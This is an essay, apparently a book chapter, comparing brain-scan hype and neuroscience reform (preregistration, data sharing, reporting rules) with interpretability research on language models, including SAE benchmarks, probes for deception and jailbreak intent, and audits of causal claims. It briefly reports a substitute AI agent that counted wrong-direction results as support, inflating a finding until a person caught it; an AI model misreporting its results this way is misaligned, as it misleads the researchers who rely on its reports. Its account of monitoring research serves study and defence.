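Many critics of brain-scan hype, inside and outside the movement, believed that a picture of a brain makes a weak argument more convincing to readers, and they could cite an experiment to support this.

In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel published a study of whether brain images make scientific reasoning more convincing. They gave 156 students short articles about invented brain studies. One article claimed that watching television improves people's maths because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. This reasoning is flawed, since unrelated activities such as listening to birdsong also activate the temporal lobe. Each article came with a brain image, a bar graph or no picture, and the students rated whether its scientific reasoning made sense. They gave higher ratings to articles with a brain image.

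In two further experiments, brain images were more persuasive than a more abstract map of brain activity, and a news story about lie detection was more persuasive with a brain image than without one. McCabe and Castel suggested that the images are persuasive because they give abstract mental processes a physical basis.

Martha Farah, who had compared the 2007 election scans to tea leaves, had doubts about this experiment too. She and Cayce Hook pointed out that a brain image shows the location of activity better than a bar graph does, an argument that Vice's *The seductive allure of neuroskepticism* describes. If an article claims that two tasks activate the same place, a reader has some reason to find the version with the image more convincing. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with bar graphs, but the image supports only the claim about location, not the conclusion that television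 improves maths.

More seriously, other researchers could not reproduce the effect. Michael, Newman and colleagues had hoped to build on it. When their attempts failed, they repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, using the news story about lie detection. They combined their data with McCabe and Castel's and concluded in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013) that a brain image had "little to no influence" on readers.

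*Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (BPS Research Digest, 2013) considered whether the public had simply become used to brain scans since 2008. It cited evidence against this, because Michael's team had also found that neuroscientific wording still made explanations more convincing. The Digest suggested that the lie-detection story already contained so much brain language that a picture added little.

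Hook and Farah ran their own experiments and again found that brain images had no special power to persuade. In a press release by Munoz, Farah said of this one question, "We are reassured!" She had already complained of an "amazingly persistent meme of the overly influential image", which she and Hook called the seductive allure of "seductive allure".

### The effect of neuroscientific wording

The phrase they were mocking comes from a second 2008 paper, by Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues, who used no images. They gave people explanations of psychological findings, one of which was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that they find it hard to set their own knowledge aside, while a bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some people read a version with an added remark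 that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, though this does not help explain the effect.

Even untrained people were quite good at telling the good explanations from the bad ones, as the public radio station KNKX (2013) reported. But the remark about the brain made the circular explanations more satisfying. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015) found a similar effect in people without advanced training.

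It isn't clear that the persuasive effect has much to do with the brain. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* pointed out that the volunteers may simply have been "Blinded with Science", in which case a remark about hormones or genes might have worked as well. It also noted that nobody knew how much the effect mattered to newspaper readers. A later article in The Psychologist found little solid evidence that neuroscience is distinctly persuasive, though commentators nearly all agreed that it was.

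Some experiments do find that brain images have an effect. Mad in America reports that Soo-hyun Im and colleagues asked 245 people to read short articles about education, and that the articles seemed more credible with brain images. Jarrett objected that the added neuroscience came from real studies and was arguably relevant, so people may have been right to give it some weight. The psychologist Nicholas Schweitzer and his colleagues found that images could matter under certain conditions, perhaps when people notice them and have little else to judge by. In a 2016 experiment, Popescu and Thompson found signs that the effect comes partly from study design and may depend on whether the article supports or criticizes using fMRI to detect states of mind.

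Social psychologists might have predicted these mixed results. According to Scientific American's *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion*, well-established theories imply that an image's influence depends on how central it is to the message and on whether readers are willing and able to think the argument through. A bored student and a worried patient may therefore respond differently to the same picture.

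When researchers pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, they found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect overall, though results differed greatly between studies. Text had a stronger effect than images. The effect was also stronger when the same person saw material both with and without neuroscience, which newspaper readers hardly ever do. Irrelevant neuroscience affected how satisfied people felt with an explanation more than how convincing they found it or what verdict they gave as mock jurors.

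The critics therefore had to give up most of their claim about pictures. In 2008 they could cite three experiments in which a brain image improved the ratings of an article. Five years later, the best estimate of the effect in experiments of that design was close to zero. They could still claim that irrelevant neuroscience wording had an effect, but only a mild one, and other kinds of scientific language may have the same effect. These results also weaken the general fear that jurors will believe anything with a brain scan attached, although the judges in Semrau's case had more specific reasons for thinking a jury would be misled.

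The critics were campaigning against overclaims, but they made one themselves when they generalized from a few experiments, at least one of them on students, to the reading public. They probably found the result easy to accept because it explained why so many people ignored them. To their credit, Farah and others who disliked brain-scan hype did as much as anyone to correct the mistake.

### Philosophers and experiments on AI explanations

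Interpretability has attracted philosophers too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field depends on unsettled concepts and that philosophers should work with it continuously. A good example of what such work can contribute is Hu and colleagues' distinction between a model containing information and using it.

Some philosophers have gone further and run the experiments themselves. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe meant to detect whether a language model believes a statement. The probes could tell true statements from false ones when the statements resembled their training data, but often failed when the statements contained the word "not". A probe might succeed on the original statements by responding to something that usually accompanies truth, such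 as being widely repeated. Running such tests is close to what Fitzgerald and his colleagues had recommended to critics of neuroscience, and a developer can act on the results more easily than on an account of who funds the field.

Other researchers have studied whether explanations make people trust an AI system too much. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people answer questions with advice from an AI system. Some saw only the advice and the system's confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their answers more accurate overall. This result is closer to what critics feared from brain scans than anything Michael's team found, because it concerns people's decisions and not just their ratings of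 an article.

Pictures of features have done somewhat better. Researchers can generate an artificial image that strongly activates one part of an image-recognition network, to show what that part responds to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed people such images and asked which of two new photographs would activate the same part more. People chose correctly 82 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, so the images helped. But they were right 92 percent of the time when shown ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same part, even though these were less striking than the artificial images.

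Neither experiment tested how a customer or an official responds to a feature labelled "deception" in a system card. Weisberg's design would suit this question well. Researchers could write several arguments that a model is safe, some sound and some circular, and include an irrelevant sentence about the model's internal features in half of them. Other readers could get a diagram of the features instead. If the additions made the circular arguments more convincing, developers would have good reason to leave them out. Critics who already assume that such diagrams fool the public are relying on the kind of intuition that failed for brain images.

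## Peer review, registered reports, shared data and reporting rules

In their 2007 letter, which Neurocritic reproduced, the 17 neuroscientists said they were distressed to see the press publish research that had not been peer reviewed. In peer review, a journal's editor sends a paper to a few specialists, who can ask for changes or advise the editor to reject it. Reviewers would probably have made Iacoboni's team explain which comparison produced each coloured patch. They might still have let the team write that Romney made voters anxious, because reviewers had let many other teams reason the same way.

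In 2001, the journal Science published the study of moral dilemmas that Poldrack later used as an example of reverse inference. In *Growing Pains for fMRI* (Miller, 2008), a news article in the same journal, Poldrack said the election column was closer to astrology than to real science. He also criticized the moral dilemmas study, but more mildly.

Reviewers also missed plain statistical errors. The Transmitter's *Flawed figures* describes how Chris Baker and his colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health checked 134 fMRI studies that five top journals had published in a single year. They found that at least 57 of the studies had used the same data to form a hypothesis and to confirm it. This mistake also inflated the correlations that Vul had publicized.

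Reviewers can easily miss selective reporting because they see only the finished paper. If a team analyses its data in 12 ways and reports the one that worked, the reviewers see only that analysis and its low p-value. Reviewers also recommend papers more often when the results support the hypothesis, as van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preregistration in practice*.

Poldrack's 2006 article made some reviewers more alert to reverse inference. Poldrack wrote that by 2011 the term had become a bad word in some quarters, but that authors very often cited the critiques as a "fig leaf" and drew the inference anyway.

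### Reviewing a study before anyone knows the results

Chris Chambers, who signed the 2007 letter, later helped to move peer review to an earlier stage. In 2013 he introduced registered reports at the journal Cortex, and more than 300 journals have since adopted the format, according to Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Practical routes to preregistration*. It works like this:

1. Before collecting data, the researchers send the journal an introduction and a methods section, with their hypotheses and the analyses that will test them.
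2. Reviewers criticize the plan while the researchers can still change it.
3. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds.
4. The researchers collect the data and carry out the plan. They can add other analyses if they label them as unplanned.
5. Reviewers check that the researchers kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the results.

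If Iacoboni's team had submitted the voter study this way, they would have had to choose the brain regions, comparisons and groups of voters before scanning anyone. That would have removed most of Farah's worry about the many ways of dividing the data. A reviewer who knew that the amygdala also responds to pleasant excitement could have asked the team to add exciting photographs for comparison. When a reviewer raises this point after a study is finished, the team can usually only soften the wording of its claim.

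Registered reports can still rely on reverse inference. A team can register a plan to treat amygdala activity as a sign of anxiety, and reviewers who are used to making the same inference may approve it. The format also has no effect on researchers who send their results to a newspaper instead of a journal.

The parapsychologist Martin Johnson started a similar scheme at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s, before *Cortex* introduced its version. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) compared 17 years of the journal's registered and unregistered studies and found circumstantial evidence that the scheme had reduced questionable research practices.

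### Fewer positive results

Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers in the field. The first hypothesis was supported in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

The 96 percent may be too high as an estimate for all of psychology, because the team counted partial support as positive and looked only at the first hypothesis. But they counted registered reports the same way, so this cannot easily explain the 52-point gap. A more serious problem is that researchers chose for themselves whether to use registered reports. They may have used them to test hypotheses they already doubted, including other people's, and those would have failed more often in any format.

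Researchers can also preregister a study without a journal by posting a dated plan in an online repository. Van den Akker's team compared 193 psychology studies preregistered this way with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and found almost the same share of positive results in both groups. They wrote that two earlier comparisons, by Toth and colleagues and by Schäfer and Schwarz, had mixed registered reports with ordinary preregistered studies.

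| Comparison | Type of preregistration | Positive results with it | Positive results without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both types | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both types | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Posted plans only | 69% | 68% |

The four teams counted results by different rules, so comparing the two percentages within a row is safer than comparing rows. Still, the gap is widest for registered reports and disappears for posted plans. This suggests that a plan does little unless somebody reviews it and a journal promises to publish the outcome. Binney's team explain that a posted plan can be weak because authors on one popular platform can keep it private indefinitely, and few if any journals require reviewers to compare it with the finished paper. A journal can also still reject the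 paper because the result is negative.

Preregistration may have other benefits. In van den Akker's comparison, the typical preregistered study had 216 participants, and the typical non-preregistered study had 116. Researchers calculated in advance how many participants they needed for 55 percent of the preregistered studies and 23 percent of the others. But van den Akker's team acknowledge that careful researchers may simply be more likely to preregister.

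Fewer positive results would not be an improvement if the studies were dull or badly done. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports from psychology and neuroscience with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and about equally novel. Some may have recognized the format and credited it for good intentions. As late as 2023, O'Mahony wrote in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* that there had been relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended.

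Uptake has been uneven even at Cortex, where registered reports made up about 10 percent of the research articles accepted from 2018 to 2022. Only one of those 62 reports included people with brain damage or another neuropsychological condition, although nearly half of the journal's ordinary articles in 2022 did. Such patients are hard to recruit, ethics approval can take months, and a plan may have to change if a patient tires. These figures do not separate out imaging studies, but laboratories that have booked expensive scanner time may also be reluctant to wait for reviewers.

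### Shared scans and reporting rules

A neuroscientist who doubts a published brain map can repeat the analysis if she can get the scans. Poldrack's group built a public archive, now called OpenNeuro, for this purpose. Researchers upload their scans with a record of what each volunteer saw or heard and when. They arrange the files in a common format, the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), so the same software can read data from any laboratory. In *The future of fMRI in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2011), Poldrack hoped that open databases would also make inferences about mental states more reliable.

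Shared data made some of the strongest corrections possible, including the one by Eklund's team. In another project, 70 teams analysed the same imaging dataset. No two used the same series of steps, and their conclusions differed substantially. Someone who read only one of those analyses would not have known how much the result depended on the team's choices.

Archives let researchers check a claim, but someone still has to do the checking, usually after the paper is published. Some scans are also hard to share. In a small survey of British neuropsychologists by Binney and colleagues, about half saw special barriers to open research in their field, and they most often named the sensitivity of patients' data.

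Reporting guidelines are meant to help readers who have only the paper. The 241 papers in Carp's survey used 207 different combinations of design and analysis steps, so readers learn very little from a phrase such as "we used standard methods". In 2016 a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, the field's main professional society, published detailed recommendations on how to describe and share MRI studies. Thomas Nichols, who corrected the claim about 40,000 fMRI papers that year, chaired the committee. The committee's checklists include items on which volunteers the researchers excluded, how they processed the scans and how they corrected for multiple comparisons.

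It is hard to tell how much the guidelines changed what papers report. The 2008 guidelines had already asked for many of these details, yet Yeung still found papers from 2017 that tested clusters without stating the preliminary threshold. Guidelines have little effect unless editors send back papers that ignore them. A paper that reports every setting can also still draw an unsound conclusion, such as inferring love from activity in the insula.

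In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to build the rules into software. Their platform, Brain Researcher, which Poldrack helped develop, supervises AI agents that analyse brain scans. Before an analysis, the researcher can fill in a "commitment card" with the question, the permitted analyses and the results that would count as success or failure. The software seals the card so that anyone can detect later changes. After the analysis, it labels each claim as accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred. The researcher also decides how far a claim may go, so a laboratory could use the system to stop an agent from reporting amygdala activity as anxiety.

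One test concerned the claim that schizophrenia affects connections between certain brain networks more than connections within them. The claim held in 12 of 24 versions of the analysis. It held in every version that used either of two connectivity measures and in none that used either of two others, so the final label was "qualified".

The platform's first answer was much more favorable because, after a fault, a substitute agent had counted every significant difference as support for the claim, including differences in the wrong direction. Almost every version therefore seemed to succeed. The automated review missed the error, but a person found it by reading the code and the results, and the developers then added a check for it. A system like this can help researchers avoid known mistakes, but people still have to find new ones.

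### Where interpretability researchers publish

Reviewers can reject a paper at large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, but not everywhere that interpretability researchers publish. Authors often post a preprint, an unreviewed version, months before a conference decides. Others post their results on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where readers can object in the comments.

Anthropic publishes much of its work on its own site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, as long papers and short monthly updates. An early example is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), whose 25 authors all listed Anthropic as their affiliation. The company released it with YouTube videos, a format that the forum post *Transformer Circuits* welcomed as novel. Chris Olah, the paper's last author, had previously published in Distill, an online journal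 known for interactive graphics.

A company's own site has room for such graphics and for hundreds of examples, and researchers can publish there as soon as they are ready. These papers also contain far more detail than the 2007 election column did, enough for Neel Nanda to reproduce the main findings about Claude's "workspace" on another model. But nobody outside the company can require changes before publication, not even the commentators Anthropic invited to respond to the workspace paper.

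### An audit of causal claims

Conference reviewers can miss weak causal claims, as an audit from May 2026 shows. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), the paper reporting the audit, examined papers that claim to have found the cause of something a model does. Such a claim depends on identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment's result implies the cause. In the toy network with units A and B, the researcher who removed B and credited the output entirely to A had assumed that only one unit could be producing it.

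Lin and Liu give an example from GPT-2, an early language model. Wang and colleagues had looked for the circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used activation patching, which means replacing activations inside the model with activations from a different sentence and observing how the answer changes. This works only if the replacement does not switch on a route that the model normally leaves unused. According to Lin and Liu, Wang and colleagues' paper did not state that assumption. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed that a related method can fail by switching on a normally unused route.

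Authors often report how well their explanation performs, such as how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces, instead of stating their assumptions. Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification". For example, the researcher who credited A could have reported a perfect score.

The main audit covered ten selected papers. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them at all. Five treated a performance measure as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two. Only two distinguished them clearly, and both were written to expose failures of existing methods.

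Eight of the ten papers came from conferences or workshops, and six of those eight discussed their assumptions in part. Neither of the two from Anthropic's site did. This is weak evidence that peer review made the difference, because the sample is tiny, Lin and Liu did not choose it at random, and one person classified the papers. Reviewers also accepted the other two conference or workshop papers, which stated no assumptions.

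Two other people then classified 30 papers and again credited none with a dedicated section on assumptions. Lin and Liu call this absence their robust finding. But the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, and an abstract rarely mentions that a paper has such a section. The 0 out of 30 result is therefore almost no evidence about what the papers contain, and presenting it as a fact about them is an overclaim.

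The coders also agreed on only 57 percent of papers when rating how far each one disclosed its assumptions. Their kappa was 0.26, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a performance measure for an argument about causes, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements. Lin and Liu acknowledge these limits and say they are not estimating how common the problem is.

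The paper takes economics as its model because economists normally say what their causal claims depend on. But it does not classify any economics papers by the same rules, so readers cannot tell how much better economists would have done.

Their remedy takes little enough effort to try without better numbers. Authors would say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim. If so, they would list its assumptions, say what evidence would count against each, and explain what happens to the conclusion if one fails. For a feature labelled "deception", a team might write, in terms a customer could understand, "We assume that the model has no other route to a deceptive answer. If it has one, removing this feature will not make the model honest."

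Lin and Liu admit that such sections could turn into boilerplate. They have good reason to worry, because some neuroscientists cited Poldrack and then ignored him. A conference would need reviewers who read the section and object when it is empty.

### Should a young field have benchmarks?

Some interpretability researchers think it is too early for strict rules. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue that sciences usually begin with observations and learn what to measure later. Biologists had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells. A physicist in the 1800s who tested rival theories of why the Sun shines would have left out the right one, because nobody had thought of nuclear reactions. They think interpretability is at a similar stage, and that even the idea of a "feature" is open to dispute.

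They object to papers that define a score, assume it captures something important, and then measure it carefully, not to numbers in general. They give an example from their own team, which tried a new way of training SAEs. The summary scores looked promising, and the researchers did not realize they had been misled until they looked at the features themselves. Lieberman and Eisenberger's z-scores for pain are an even better example from neuroscience, because they were precise but answered the wrong question.

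Olah and Jermyn propose that researchers look for patterns too complex to be noise or a by-product of the method. Robert Hooke did not need a p-value when he saw cells through a microscope, and the cells would still have been there even if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects first.

It is hard to know when a pattern has some other source. They acknowledge this themselves, citing saliency maps whose striking structure comes mostly from the original photograph. Similarly, Coconut's latent thoughts looked like an orderly search, but the model barely relied on them. So the standard is reasonable only if researchers also run null tests.

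Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who also works on interpretability, has some sympathy with this argument but is wary of it. Linguistics has spent decades in the exploratory stage. Noam Chomsky called his 1995 approach to grammar a "program" rather than a theory, and linguists joke that it still hasn't become a theory.

Potts worries mainly about who gets heard. A benchmark is a shared test on which anyone can try a method, so an unknown researcher with an odd idea can win attention by scoring well. Without one, he thinks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. He admits to some sour grapes, since Anthropic's ideas always find an audience and his own group usually needs a good benchmark result to find one.

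He and his colleagues had built such a test, AxBench, in a few months and on a small budget. It compares ways of steering a model towards a concept. SAEs did poorly, and on the basic task no method that changed the model's activations beat asking for the concept in the prompt. Anthropic had not compared Golden Gate Claude with prompting. Other researchers later replied that SAEs can beat simple baselines. That exchange supports Potts, because both sides could argue about results on a common task. It does not show that AxBench measures what matters, and a method that steers badly might still help someone understand a model.

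The two positions conflict less when we consider what a paper claims. A researcher who reports a strange new structure in a network may have no sensible metric to report. But a company that says its tool detects deception has already chosen what to measure, so Olah and Jermyn's argument doesn't justify leaving out the tool's error rates.

### Open models and plans made in advance

Copying an open model is easy, but the tools for studying it can be expensive to make. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma models. Training the SAEs took over 20 percent as much computation as training GPT-3. Potts estimates that repeating this training would cost more than $200,000, not counting the cost of running the models and storing their activations. Few university groups could afford that, so the release helps them much as OpenNeuro helps a neuroscientist without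 a scanner.

Open tools let a sceptic repeat the published analysis, but they don't show how many features the researchers looked at before choosing the one in the paper. Preregistration, where researchers record their plan in advance, would show this. Machine-learning researchers tried it at workshops around 2020, including two at NeurIPS.

Registered reports need some changes to work for interpretability. A neuroscientist would struggle to scan 40 people in secret before registering her plan, but a researcher with a copy of an open model could run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register the plan the next day, already knowing the result. To prevent this, another team could hold back the test material. Researchers who think they have found a "deception" feature, for example, would register the feature, its alarm threshold and the false-alarm rate they expect before the other team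 gives them 10,000 answers they have never seen.

A journal's promise to publish whatever the result matters less in interpretability than in psychology, because anyone can post a failed experiment on a forum immediately. But someone still has to want to write it up, and researchers in other fields have mostly preferred to write up experiments that worked.

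## Public correction among interpretability researchers

Interpretability claims often reach the public before anyone outside the company making them can object, so other researchers have to correct them afterwards. They have done this most thoroughly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which went from the field's favourite method to one that many researchers doubted in under a year.

### Ten months of enthusiasm

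Christopher Potts, the Stanford linguist who helped build AxBench, dates the SAE boom from May 2024, the time of Golden Gate Claude. He recalls that for the next ten months people said "mech interp" when they meant SAEs, though the term covers any attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computations, and that junior researchers were baffled when he mentioned alternatives. In August 2024 he wrote publicly that the convergence on SAEs looked premature because they had no record of successes to justify it.

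Many researchers hoped that SAE features would turn out to be the true set of concepts inside a model, which a safety team could then search for signs of deception. But as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later pointed out, nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare the features with. Most studies therefore measured how well an SAE rebuilt the model's activations. An SAE could do that well and still not help with a practical task, and the obvious way to check was to compare it with a simpler method on such a task.

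### AxBench

In January 2025, *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, reported a large comparison of this kind, which tested SAEs against about a dozen other methods. It used Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, and drew 500 concepts at a time from its feature labels. In the detection task, a method had to pick out texts that contained a concept. In the steering task, it had to make a Gemma model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction.

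Another AI model graded each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any grade makes the whole score zero. For example, if the user asks for a pancake recipe and the model writes a fluent page about the Golden Gate Bridge with no recipe in it, the answer scores zero.

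| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LoRA | 0.62 | not tested |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| SAE feature with its existing label | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.91 |

LoRA is a form of further training that takes little compute and adjusts a small number of extra weights. The toy cat probe uses the difference of averages. The detection score is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher rating than a random text without it.

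The SAEs' poor detection score came largely from bad feature labels. When the team instead picked the feature that best matched a set of labelled examples, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.92. But a classifier that counted words in the text, without looking inside the model, did about as well. The better-chosen features were also no better at steering the model than the original ones.

Wu and colleagues repeated the detection test with 3,600 extra texts that lacked the concept, so only about 1 percent of the texts contained it. The ranking of the methods hardly changed in this version, which is closer to searching for a rare deceptive answer.

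Prompting is a strong baseline because developers train chat models to follow prompts. It is also what an ordinary customer would try first. SAEs beat several other methods that steer a model through its internals, so AxBench's results were discouraging for most research on such methods, not just SAEs.

### A hundred and thirteen datasets

SAEs might still have been useful for building probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* One task was to tell front-page headlines from those further back in the newspaper.

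They tested how much SAEs would add for someone who already had the standard tools. For each dataset, they trained several ordinary classifiers, picked the best one on a validation set, and measured its accuracy on fresh examples. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. They tried conditions in which they expected SAEs to help, such as very few training examples, wrong labels, or test data of a different kind from the training data. The SAE probes gave no advantage in any of these conditions.

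The lead researchers were frank about how close they came to reporting the opposite. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results initially "tricked" them, and that the gains vanished when they looked harder for a good baseline. For instance, SAE probes at first beat ordinary probes only 2.2 percent of the time. That rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE probes could use every word of a text while the ordinary probes still used only the last, then fell to 8.7 percent once the ordinary probes could use every word too.

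A reader objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than ordinary probes in this comparison, because the team had taken activations from the same layer for every task and a concept might be easier to find in another layer. Ordinary probes could make up for that by combining many weakly related signals, while an SAE probe was limited to a few features. One reply accepted the point in principle but doubted that it would make much difference, and nobody in the exchange had run the test that would settle it.

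### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues at DeepMind announced that they were deprioritizing fundamental research on SAEs. They had more to lose than most, since DeepMind had used an enormous amount of computation on its Gemma Scope SAEs.

In their own experiment, they trained probes to recognize a user's harmful intent, including in prompts with a "jailbreak", text meant to trick the model into complying. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. Then they tested the probes on different prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They had expected a probe built on a few SAE features to perform better on these new prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

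Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probes on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the main test. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly favoured the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned the wrong patterns.

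The researchers still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating odd behaviour, but they speculated that the field as a whole had invested too much in them. LessWrong, the forum where they posted the results, added the post to its curated selection partly because it reported negative results, which few journals would have done.

### What exactly had failed?

Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, disagreed about what the experiment had tested. He thought it tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on only a few concepts. An SAE could split activations perfectly into human concepts, he argued, and still not produce a probe that works better on new jailbreaks. He had never thought there was a strong case that relying on few concepts would help, though he was glad somebody had checked.

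A member of the DeepMind team replied that they had based the decision on many disappointments, including this one. The team member argued that if SAEs were such an advance, finding a use for them should not be so hard. A slightly worse result would have been acceptable, the team member said, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had missed the concept.

Marks's argument is sound within its limits, but it weakens the case for interpretability as a whole. He accepted that when a simple method that doesn't involve interpretability beats an SAE, people should lower their opinion of the field and not only of SAEs. He gave an example from his own work, a game in which teams looked for a hidden flaw in a model. This appears to be the exercise that Amodei cited in April 2025 as a first step toward practical value. Marks and his colleagues had found that semantic search, which searches the training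 data by meaning, was a good alternative to the SAE.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. They argue that in all the failed tests, the researcher named a concept in advance and the SAE had to find it or act on it, and that SAEs do better when nobody knows what to look for. For example, given thousands of news headlines and the number of readers each attracted, an SAE can suggest which themes attract readers.

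This distinction is useful, and it fits the DeepMind team's experience with its faulty dataset. But Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing which results were good, and one of their two main successes was a study led by Movva. A better test would be to predict how SAEs will do on tasks that nobody has tried. The distinction also doesn't help a company that wants an alarm for deception, because the company has named that concept in advance.

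### A partial rebuttal in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen made the strongest defence of SAEs as a steering method in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They suspected that the features in AxBench had poor labels. Wu and colleagues had already suspected this and suggested trying better labels.

Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to the SAE feature that was active most reliably on posts with that tag, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. Steering with these features worked far better than SAE steering had in AxBench. On several sites, the scores were close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but still below prompting.

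In the title, SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", while in the abstract they come close to LoRA. Both can be true because AxBench's simple baselines included a difference of averages, which scored much lower than LoRA. But a reader who saw only the title would probably not guess that the simplest baseline, asking the model, still performed best.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, where the concepts were different and often more awkward. Prompting did better on the new topics than on the old ones, so LoRA might have done better on them too. They reply that easier topics alone would not explain why the SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the grade for including the concept. That result is good evidence that their labels are right, but it doesn't show that SAEs would match LoRA on the same topics, or that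 an SAE has a usable feature for a topic outside the 50 best.

They also write, incorrectly, that Wu and colleagues used the same steering strength for every feature in AxBench. The AxBench paper states that the team chose the strength separately for each concept. Potts answered the rebuttal with a comic rap that makes fun of SAEs in one verse and of his own group's methods in the next.

### Did the outsiders count?

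Potts complains that most negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight, and that attitudes changed only when influential insiders began to criticize the method. The change was then so abrupt that he considered it irrational too. In his view, the evidence had shown that SAEs were useful for fewer tasks than people thought, but many concluded that interpretability research as a whole was worthless.

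Smith and colleagues' announcement is evidence against him, because it shows that at least one group of insiders took Stanford's work into account. They wrote that their own results were disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction, and they cited three other projects with negative results, including AxBench. Peng and colleagues also describe the decision to change direction as a response to AxBench and the probing study.

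But the other two projects came partly from insiders. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of the DeepMind team co-wrote the probing study, and Nanda had supervised its lead researchers. Arthur Conmy, also on the team, co-wrote the third project, on removing dangerous knowledge from models. Even AxBench, the one result from a separate group, thanks Nanda for suggestions on how to choose SAE features.

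Both accounts may be right about different people. AxBench helped persuade the DeepMind team, whose announcement may have persuaded everyone else. The announcement came only two months after AxBench, and without a survey of researchers' opinions in between, nobody can say how much each contributed. Potts also has a stake in the answer because he co-wrote AxBench, in which his group's steering method performed best among those that change a model's activations.

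It is reasonable to find criticism of SAEs more convincing when it comes from insiders, because a team that has built hundreds of them would like them to work, while a rival may be promoting something else. But that doesn't justify ignoring a benchmark with public code and data, which any sceptic could have rerun in January.

### The case against the whole project

The argument reached a wider public in May 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that researchers should stop betting on mechanistic interpretability. They compare a language model to the weather, which nobody predicts by following single molecules. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a model that takes up terabytes to a paragraph without losing the unusual cases where accidents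 happen. They also argue that Amodei's MRI comparison undermines his own case, since an MRI scan shows blood flow and cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron.

The argument about size proves less than they suggest. An explanation of one answer can be short even if a description of the whole model can't be, just as a forecaster can explain tomorrow's rain in a sentence. But the argument is a serious objection to the hope of listing everything a model might do, and a company that wants to rule out deception needs something close to such a list.

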